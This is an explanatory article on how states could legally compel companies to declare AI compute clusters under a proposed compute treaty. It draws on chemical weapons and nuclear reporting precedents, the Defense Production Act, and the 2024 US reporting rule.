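# National laws requiring private operators to declare compute clusters under an AI treaty

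## Why a compute treaty would need domestic law

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement that would limit or monitor the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted texts and worked out methods of checking compliance. Their proposals generally start with each state reporting the large groups of AI chips on its territory to an international organization. Companies own most of the chips, so a government that joined such a treaty would be promising figures that it mostly does not have, and it would need a domestic law to get them from the owners. Lawyers call this implementing legislation, meaning a statute, usually with detailed regulations under it, that turns a state's treaty promises into duties for people and companies.

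### What there is to count

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. These calculations are most of the work of training an AI model, when software adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and of running the model afterwards. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers wire thousands of them together into a cluster that works on one job. A data center is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling. One data center may hold several clusters that belong to different companies, and its owner may own no chips. Because chips differ in speed, proposals use H100-equivalents to count them. One unit is the speed of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

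Computer chips appeal to treaty drafters because they are physical objects, whereas the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are information that anyone can copy unseen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their plan on this difference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, that frontier development takes thousands of them, and that the supply chain is concentrated.

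A count of a cluster's chips also gives an upper limit on the training it can do. The number of operations a cluster can perform is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the time available. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a low-precision format that suits AI training. In the MIRI draft, monitoring of training runs starts at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and prohibition at 10<sup>24</sup>. A small undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s running at half their top speed could reach the first threshold in about a week and the second in about two years.

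Counting operations is an imperfect way to measure what a model can do, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues accept that a new method that needs fewer chips would probably require revising the agreement and make it much harder to enforce.

Outsiders also cannot see every cluster. The same authors estimate that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. The authors are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Yet their draft covers clusters of just over 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Satellites and power records might be enough to find the largest sites. For the many smaller ones, a government would depend heavily on owners declaring them, which owners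 are more likely to do if the law requires it.

### What ratification does inside a country

A treaty is a contract between states. A state that ratifies one formally accepts its terms, becomes a State Party, and is obliged to the other parties to carry them out. How the treaty affects people and companies inside the country depends on that country's constitution. In dualist systems, such as those of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ratification changes nobody's rights or duties until parliament passes a statute. In monist systems, such as those of the Netherlands and France, a ratified and published treaty becomes part of domestic law, and courts can apply some of its provisions directly, which is known as direct effect.

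The United States falls between the two. Its constitution makes treaties supreme law, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that domestic courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it or the treaty is self-executing, meaning that its terms show an intention to operate without further legislation.

Even a monist state, where treaties can take effect without a statute, would almost certainly need one for a compute treaty on the lines now proposed. The Dutch constitution, which is among the most open to treaties, gives direct effect only to provisions whose content can bind everyone. Article V of the MIRI draft, which opens with "Each Party ensures that within their jurisdiction", requires states to ensure that covered clusters (those large enough to fall under the duty) are in declared facilities. It does not specify whether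 the chip owner, the landlord or the customer must file, what the filing should contain, or which office should receive it, so a judge would have nothing to enforce against a company.

Penalties are even harder to impose without domestic law. In most legal systems, courts can punish only conduct that was already an offense under the law when it occurred, and arms control treaties leave each state to define the offenses. Officials would also need legal authority to demand records and enter premises. A company that has promised its customers confidentiality would want a law requiring disclosure before it handed over information about them.

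The draft treaty would also need domestic law to put changes to its size threshold into effect. Under Article III, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay would pose a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days without further approval. Few parliaments can amend a statute that quickly, so the implementing legislation would presumably have to let a minister or agency adopt the new figure. It would presumably also have to specify when the figure starts to apply to companies.

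The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, bars a state from citing its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty (Article 27). A government that ratified a compute treaty but passed the necessary statute two years later could therefore be in breach for those two years, even though companies that declared nothing in that time had broken no law.

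### The chemical industry as precedent

The fullest precedent for declarations by a private industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and now has 193 member states. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks compliance. The convention had to cover civilian industry as well as arsenals, because ordinary factories handle many of the same substances. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes and is one chemical step away from mustard gas. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules according to the danger they pose and their commercial use. States must declare plants that work with listed chemicals above set quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of those plants, most of which belong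 to companies with no connection to weapons.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each State Party to enact the convention's prohibitions in domestic law, including criminal law, and to designate a national authority as the point of contact with the OPCW. The United States, a leading sponsor of the convention, ratified it in April 1997 and owed its first industry declaration within weeks. But Congress did not pass the Implementation Act until October 1998, and the Department of Commerce did not publish the reporting rules for industry until the end of 1999. For more than two years, the United States could not deliver the data it had promised because no rule yet specified what its chemical companies had to file.

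### The chain from company to treaty body

If an AI treaty followed the CWC arrangement, the declarant, meaning the person or company legally bound to file, would send the national authority a declaration stating what cluster exists, where it is and who is responsible for it. The national authority would check and combine the declarations and report to the treaty body, which would compare the reports of different states and arrange inspections.

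Suppose a company keeps 2,000 AI chips in a rented hall outside Dublin. Irish law would require the company to declare them, and an Irish office would add them to the national total. If another State Party had reported exporting 3,000 chips to the same company, the treaty body would ask the Irish government where the other 1,000 had gone, and the Irish office would ask the company.

Domestic law governs what companies report to their government, and the treaty governs what that government reports to the treaty body. A company that hides a cluster in Ireland, for example, breaks Irish law and faces an Irish penalty. The treaty body has no claim against the company and must take the matter up with Ireland. Its figures can therefore be no better than the national ones unless its inspectors or other states obtain information independently.

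The CWC is only a partial model for compute. A chemical plant stays in one place, and the firm that owns it usually runs it. Owners can move chips by truck, and a customer on another continent can rent them by the hour, so the owner, operator and user of one cluster may be three companies in three countries. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to submit a first register, while first declarations under the CWC were due 30 days after entry into force. But Congress and the Commerce Department took longer than 120 days to implement the CWC in the 1990s, so a state that meant to comply would need its statute ready before it ratified.

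### What the proposals provide

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed text. It would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body as the treaty body. States would ensure that all covered clusters are in declared, monitored facilities and keep the register up to date. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

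Scher and colleagues say little about the domestic law each country would need. They note that states can legally require reporting of all clusters above the threshold, and list this alongside sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigation as ways to locate chips. They cite two precedents for binding private industry: the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), with its Commerce Department regulations, and the amendment of the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They add that the Fifth Amendment would allow the American government to take chips for public purposes if it paid compensation. Article V of their proposed agreement has no counterpart to the CWC's requirement that states pass legislation and designate a national authority. They acknowledge that precedent shows such measures are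 feasible, but not that they would work for AI.

In a different model, governments would first introduce their own rules for frontier AI, including requirements for risk assessments, approval before training, and reports on data-center use. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, would then harmonize and monitor the national regimes. A companion agreement would deny imports of advanced chips to any state whose regime the agency had not certified, giving governments a motive to legislate. However, the design largely leaves open what the law would say about who must report, to which office, and under what penalty.

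Research on verification assumes that declarations will be filed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. They propose six layers of evidence for both tasks: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They judge that the technical layers still need substantial research before they could resist a determined cheat, while the layers that rely on people could start sooner.

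All six test or supplement an account that somebody has already given. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so these accounts would come from perhaps only the largest operators. Even those operators would need a legal reason to give one, and employees who reported a false declaration would need protection under their own country's employment law.

The proposals understandably leave out domestic law, since they are written for negotiators and constitutions differ too much for one model statute to suit every state. But the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same variety and wrote the duty to legislate into the treaty itself.

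### Where matters stand in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and the diplomacy of autumn 2026 has not changed that. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions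 that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. None of these involves counting chips or declaring clusters. The Chinese foreign ministry's record of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

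Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders on the same day was even less encouraging for supporters of a treaty. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) follows the White House press pool's version, which has "robust regulation" instead. That wording would mean he also objects to strict domestic rules.

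A United Nations committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on November 25 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the text would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. This falls far short of an inventory of chips.

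Pressure for something stronger comes mainly from outside government. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urge international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, ask governments to treat AI as they have treated nuclear weapons and infectious disease.

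US law controls where AI chips go, but these controls are unilateral and aimed at China. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Until there is a treaty, a legislature that wants companies to declare their clusters has no international obligation to implement and must find a legal basis in domestic law.

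## Setting up a national authority on the chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves most of the work of implementation to each government. Article VII, which covers implementation, has only seven short paragraphs. It requires each State Party to enact the prohibitions at home, have a national authority, apply its criminal law on the subject to its citizens abroad, inform the OPCW of the laws it has passed, and protect confidential information from the OPCW. A compute treaty could borrow this text with few changes, but the text would give governments little practical guidance. The statutes, decrees and filing rules that states have built on Article VII since the 1990s are better sources for that.

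### From ratification to the first declaration

A state begins by choosing its national authority. It may "designate" an existing ministry or "establish" a new body, and it must notify the OPCW of its choice when the convention takes effect for that state. Its first declaration on industry is due thirty days later. An authority without the legal power to demand information on its first day will therefore miss this deadline, as the American one did.

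Parliament then passes the act, and a ministry issues the regulations under it. This pattern recurs in the OPCW's collection of national laws. Canada passed its act in 1995 and has separate regulations on declarations, while France followed a June 1998 law with decrees and ministerial orders until late 2002. According to the OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementing Legislation*, the quantities that trigger a declaration normally belong in the regulations. Officials can then change them without going back to parliament.

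Companies must then file declarations. Under New Zealand's act, anyone who makes, holds or uses the relevant chemicals must notify the responsible agency of the chemicals and the facility, keep records, and send in reports based on those records at set intervals. *Measures to Implement the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 1999) reuses this clause in a prototype statute for states that have none. The prototype's 22 sections come almost entirely from acts that other states had already passed.

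The companies' deadline has to fall before the state's. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) reports that Sweden asked companies for the previous year's figures by January 15. The convention gives states until the end of March, which leaves officials time to check the filings. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) advises national authorities to compare filings with other sources, find discrepancies before submitting anything to The Hague, and require plants to keep the records behind their figures. Tanzman and Kellman also recommend a uniform format, because officials have to add the companies' figures together. The authority then compiles the filings into the national declaration and submits it.

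The same order of work would suit a compute treaty. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for a first register. If officials wanted a month of that for checking, companies would have about 90 days, provided the regulations and the form were ready when the treaty took effect.

### What the law must contain

In 2013 the convention's members agreed on seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons or plants to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) assesses every member against them, relying mostly on the states' own reports. About two-thirds of members have all seven in place. The compute counterparts below are inferences from the chemical rules, since no compute treaty yet prescribes any.

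| Initial measure | Under the CWC | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Chemical weapon, toxic chemical, precursor, permitted purpose | AI chip, H100-equivalent, covered cluster |
| Control regime | Controls on listed chemicals and reports on their import and export | Reports on the import and export of AI chips |
| Prohibitions | No making, holding or using chemical weapons; limits on listed chemicals | No covered cluster outside a declared facility; no training above the treaty's limit |
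| Penalties | Criminal penalties for breaches | Penalties for those acts and for failing to declare |
| Reach abroad | Criminal law follows citizens abroad | The same for citizens, and probably for companies |
| Power to make regulations | Ministries can issue detailed rules | An agency can set the size threshold, the form and the deadlines |
| National authority | A contact point for the OPCW and other states | A contact point for the treaty body and other states |

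Copying the first measure could cause trouble. The prototype statute includes a Canadian clause under which every term has the same meaning as in the convention. That works for chemicals because the convention's terms are precise. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, add that other hardware may count if it can be effectively repurposed, and note that an annex would have to be more exact. A statute that imported this wording would leave a company unsure whether its graphics processors exposed it to criminal liability. The national regulations would need a list of chip models, or at least a formula that an engineer could apply to a data sheet.

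States with declarable plants need further measures.

| Additional measure | Under the CWC | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Facility declarations | Plants that handle listed chemicals, and plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals | Covered clusters, and perhaps data centers with enough power and cooling to house one |
| Licensing | Plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group | Clusters that may carry out monitored training |
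| Activity reports | Production of listed chemicals, and for Schedule 2 also processing and consumption | Training runs above the monitoring threshold |
| Inspection | Access for OPCW inspectors and help from the plant's staff | Access to data halls and help from landlord and operator |
| Confidentiality | Protection of what companies disclose | Protection of customers' identities, sites and cluster designs |

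The activity reports would be a large task in themselves. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state must report each training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it starts, along with all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations the run will use. The implementing legislation would therefore have to require one filing about hardware and another about its use, and different companies might hold the information for each.

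Dividing states into those with and without plants makes sense for chemicals, because many countries have no declarable industry, but it would make less sense for compute. At a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a single university or bank could put a country in the group with declarable facilities, and a new data center could do so within a year or two. Tanzman and Kellman advised even states without a chemical industry to legislate as if one might arrive, partly so that investors would know the rules in advance. A compute treaty would do better to require the full set of measures from every state.

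### One office or several

According to the OPCW, a national authority may be one or two people in a ministry or a separate agency, depending mainly on how much the country has to declare. Most states have set up a committee of ministries, usually chaired by the foreign ministry. The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008) is a template for governments that want this arrangement. Under the decree, a board makes the decisions and a secretariat does the daily work. The secretariat keeps a national registry, compiles the declarations and accompanies international inspectors. It can also require any person or company to supply relevant information. This may be its most useful power because it covers companies that haven't filed a declaration.

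The decree suggests thirteen seats on the board, ten for ministries, police and customs and three for a university, the chamber of commerce and the chemical industry association. For compute, a government might replace the agriculture and health ministries with its energy regulator and digital ministry. The industry seat is more of a problem because a few cloud companies own a large share of the world's AI chips and would probably dominate any association. Through that seat, they could help supervise the office that holds their competitors' filings. A separate advisory committee with no access to the filings would be safer, and some states already attach advisory boards to their national authorities.

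In the United States, an executive order makes the State Department the national authority and has the Commerce Department write the rules for companies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) collects the declarations and can contact any company to check its compliance. A company that is unsure whether its chemical is on the list can ask the bureau, which answers in writing within ten working days. If a company files a declaration that the rules do not require, the bureau returns it and keeps no copy. Both practices would suit a compute law, because many cluster owners would be unsure whether the law covered them and reluctant to let the government keep details of their equipment unnecessarily. The bureau also administers American export controls on AI chips, so it would be the obvious choice to collect cluster declarations.

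The US Commerce Department's chemical weapons rules do not cover the Defense Department, which owns the only two American facilities that may make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes. Military clusters and those at government laboratories would likewise need a separate way to report to the national authority. Finland addressed this problem for chemicals by giving its authority the right to obtain the necessary information from other government offices.

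India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives nearly all the work to one body, the National Authority. It deals with the OPCW, demands information from companies, prepares and submits the declarations, and carries out its own inspections. It can also order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, a threat that would be especially serious for a data center. But the act gives the task of registering companies that handle the chemicals to a separate office that the government chooses. When the government brought the act into force in July 2005, nearly nine years after India had ratified the convention, it left out the section on registration. The National Authority could therefore demand a return from any company, but it had no compulsory register under the act to use in identifying which companies to ask. In 2012 parliament amended the registration section to allow exemptions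 and minimum quantities.

Tanzman and Kellman see advantages both in a single office and in dividing the work among agencies. With a single office, such as Sweden's inspectorate for strategic products, everyone knows who is responsible, and enforcement is its main job. Dividing the work lets each task go to the agency that understands it, and some constitutions may not allow one agency to do everything. In Belarus, the foreign ministry coordinated the work of eight other bodies, including customs and the commander of the frontier forces. The drawback of dividing the work is poor communication. The OPCW reports that some national authorities have no full overview of their own country's legislation on the convention, and that other ministries may not tell them when it changes.

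In countries with many compute clusters, it seems best for a regulator that already deals with data centers to collect the declarations and for the foreign ministry to send them to the treaty body. The foreign ministry is unlikely to understand the hardware, and the regulator could start collecting sooner. France has a similar arrangement for chemicals. The industry minister compiles the declarations for most civilian plants, the defense minister compiles those for military sites, and the foreign minister sends them to the OPCW. Most importantly, each company should have only one office to file with.

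### Where the chemical model needs redesign

A compute law could copy most of the offices and powers created by chemical weapons laws, because they depend little on what companies have to declare. The rules on what triggers a declaration, when it is due and what it covers are much more specific to chemicals.

Chemical declarations are based on a list of chemicals and an annual quantity. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and a state must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it in a year. The plant's manager can check this from the stock records. The MIRI draft defines a covered cluster as a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, where the chips are in the same place, share a connection between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same jobs. An owner can therefore create a covered cluster by connecting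 existing servers with a cable. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip servers in one building as an example. If three tenants owned one server each, none would reach the threshold alone, but on a literal reading the three servers would still form one covered cluster. The landlord might be the only person who knew that all three were there.

An annual filing schedule suits compute clusters even less. At the 16-bit precision that the draft uses to rate chips, a thousand H100s running at half their top speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about 23 days. In a lower-precision format they would take about half as long. A company could assemble such a cluster after one January filing and break it up long before the next. The convention's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are a better model because they require advance notice. In the Bureau of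 Industry and Security's version, a company must file 200 days before a new facility begins making more than 100 grams of these chemicals a year, and again 200 days before it changes the facility's technical layout. It must normally give 45 days' notice of an import or export.

A compute law could similarly require a filing before an operator switches on, enlarges or moves a covered cluster. Two hundred days' notice would probably be too long for equipment that companies install in weeks and that loses value quickly. Few chemical companies make Schedule 1 chemicals in quantities that require advance notice, but the compute rule would apply to every declarant, so the national authority would need staff to handle filings all year.

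Remote use has no real parallel in the chemical industry. A chemical company knows what it produces, but a cloud provider often knows only who its customers are and roughly how heavily they use its chips, not what they are computing. A declaration of hardware would therefore reveal little about its use. The convention's reports on imports and exports are also designed for goods that cross a border. Customs officers can count chips at the border, but they cannot count computing time that a customer rents from abroad.

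The last difficulty is keeping the threshold up to date. The convention's members added chemicals to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. By July 2025, 99 of the 193 members had either not put the change into national law or not told the OPCW that they had. Some states copy the list into an act or a regulation, which they then have to amend when the list changes. Others refer directly to the convention's list, so changes take effect without new legislation. India reprinted parts of the convention in a schedule to its act, but the government can amend that schedule by official notice.

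Compute thresholds may have to change far more often than the list of chemicals. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. To give the same assurance, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two, close to what hobbyists own. Their draft restricts AI research partly to slow this decline. The quickest way to keep national law current would be to refer directly to the treaty body's latest figure, but some constitutions may not let a foreign body redefine a crime. In those countries, a minister would have to adopt each new figure.

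### The nuclear comparison

The United States set up company reporting a second time for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access than ordinary nuclear safeguards do. Congress passed the implementing act in 2006, and the Commerce Department published its reporting rules in October 2008. The protocol took effect for the United States in January 2009, so this time companies had their instructions before the first declaration was due.

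Federal agencies divide the work by type of site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects reports from the sites it licenses, the Energy Department covers its own, and the Bureau of Industry and Security handles most of the rest, including manufacturers of parts for enrichment centrifuges and laboratories that study the nuclear fuel cycle without using nuclear material. Companies update their reports every year and report exports of listed equipment every quarter. In one respect this is a closer precedent for compute than the chemical rules, because a company may have to report based on the machines it builds, even if it never handles uranium.

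It also allows the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to withhold information and refuse access where national security is directly at stake. This exception does little harm in the protocol, which was never meant to limit the country's openly acknowledged nuclear arsenal. It would seriously weaken a compute treaty, because a military AI cluster can train the same models as a commercial one. If the United States and China both claimed the exception, neither could tell from the register how much computing power the other had.

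## Finding the legal power to compel declarations

A government can require companies to declare their clusters by passing a new statute, by using a power it already holds to survey industry or respond to an emergency, or by attaching the duty to a license. A statute can cover every owner and provide for inspections and penalties, but legislatures are slow. Existing powers are quicker to use, but legislators designed them for other purposes and often gave them an expiry date. The United States has tried both a new statute, for chemicals in 1998, and an existing survey power, for AI in 2024.

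### The American chemical statute

The United States was late in implementing the CWC mainly because of a dispute over Iran sanctions. The Senate passed an implementing bill in May 1997, within weeks of ratification. The House attached its version to sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile program, and President Bill Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress then passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act that October as part of a large spending law.

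The Commerce Department still had to write the rules. The draft *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), gave the public 30 days to comment and companies 90 days to file after the final version appeared.

| Date | Step | Days after the convention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 29, 1997 | Convention takes effect | 0 |
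| May 29, 1997 | First American industry declaration due | 30 |
| October 21, 1998 | Implementation Act becomes law | 540 |
| June 25, 1999 | Executive order assigns the work to Commerce and other departments | 787 |
| July 21, 1999 | Commerce proposes rules for industry | 813 |
| December 30, 1999 | Commerce publishes the final rules | 975 |
| End of March 2000 | Companies' first filings due | about 1,065 |

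The final rules came 32 months after the convention took effect, about eight times the MIRI draft's 120 days. The veto caused only part of the delay. Commerce published the rules 14 months after the act became law, so the United States would have missed a 120-day deadline even if the act had become law the day the convention took effect.

Commerce moved faster on exports, issuing those controls in May 1999 as an interim rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Congress could tell it to use an interim rule for compute too. Commerce also used an older emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict chemical imports from countries outside the convention. The American system therefore combined a new statute with existing powers from the start.

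Under the 1998 act, companies must supply only the reports that the national authority reasonably needs for its own reports to the OPCW. A similar clause would reassure cluster owners but would also prevent officials from adding questions for domestic purposes, such as planning the electricity grid.

### Britain and China

In the United Kingdom, a dualist state, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and the government ratified the convention the following month, nearly a year before it took effect. A British government usually commands a majority in the House of Commons, so it can promise legislation with more confidence than an American president can.

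The British act lets the government collect information in two steps. Under section 23, a minister can make regulations requiring everyone who fits a description, such as users of a particular chemical, to identify themselves. Under section 22, the minister can then send them notices demanding specific information for the purposes of the convention. Anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offense. This approach would suit compute well, because the regulations could describe anyone who owns more than a certain number of AI chips, and officials could revise the questions in the notices as hardware changed.

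China acted earlier still, and without a statute. In December 1995 its cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations that require anyone who makes, trades or uses controlled chemicals to report to industry officials. The State Council could presumably regulate clusters the same way, and quickly. But under China's Legislation Law only the national legislature can create crimes, so imprisoning someone for hiding a cluster would require a new law unless an existing offense covered it.

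### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 rule

An American president who wanted figures on compute clusters before Congress required operators to declare them would probably use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government direct industry toward military needs. It lets the president demand reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

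President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act for AI in Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified, sooner than it realistically could have under a new statute.

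The department then proposed to make the reporting permanent. Its draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. They would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security if they did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

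- train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision that the MIRI draft uses.

Notifications would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, then 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven to clarify any unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

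The draft has gaps as a model for a treaty register. The executive order covered possession of a cluster, but the proposed text covers only acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. Read literally, the text would not have required a company to report a cluster it already owned when the rule took effect. It also requires no separate filing when an owner sells, moves or dismantles a cluster. The bureau would have built up a record of acquisitions, whereas a treaty body needs to know what exists now and where it is. The rule required the bureau's questions to address four topics, all concerning AI models and their safety. The bureau could also have asked about a cluster's location, but the rule did not require it to.

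The most serious objection was to the legal basis. Critics of the executive order argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to increase production and had not authorized the president to use it to supervise a new technology. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024. Commerce answered that weapons, satellites and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI, so the government had to know which companies could supply it and whether their models were reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) also presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of defense industries.

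Other commenters wanted the system to collect more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* giving individual employees and outside parties a voluntary way to report. Under a treaty, such reports would give officials something to compare with a company's own declaration.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed, and Commerce has not made the rule final. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but did not change the underlying power. A later president could order another survey if the Defense Production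 Act were still in force.

### Why a survey power is a weak basis for a treaty

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, which do not include the power to demand information. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. As of December 5, the power has less than a week left unless Congress extends it again.

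A House bill would extend the act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but that the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, once from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If the 2024 rule had been in force, companies' filings would have been due on October 15, 2025, when Commerce had no current power to demand them, but the treaty obligation would have continued.

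The purpose of the declarations is another legal weakness. Commerce said it needed the data partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of AI models, while a compute treaty would restrict it. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have already stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. Courts may now be less tolerant of this. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

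Commerce could reply that filing a report is a modest burden and that it still surveys industries under the act. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that Commerce would help survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to 3D printing for defense. A one-time count of large clusters closely resembles that survey and would probably survive a challenge. A permanent register for an international organization would be harder to defend as a study of the defense industry.

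The government would also have trouble sharing the data it collected. The act prohibits disclosure of confidential survey data unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. A president might well do so for a treaty, but it would be awkward to argue that national defense required giving the locations of American clusters to a foreign-based organization. This problem doesn't arise under the CWC statute, because the government collects that data for the OPCW in the first place.

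Finally, the 2024 rule was easy to adopt because it covered so few companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. It could therefore certify that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, so it did not have to do a formal analysis. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover startups, universities and small hosting companies. Commerce could hardly certify the same for that rule, and the extra analysis would take longer than a 120-day deadline allows.

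The survey power may be most useful before a treaty exists. A president could order a one-time count of American clusters during negotiations, so that negotiators would know what they were offering to declare and Congress would know how many companies its statute would affect.

### License conditions

The government could instead make declarations a condition of benefits such as export licenses, leases of federal land, research grants and government contracts. An applicant would agree to report its clusters, and the agency could withdraw the benefit if the applicant failed to report them.

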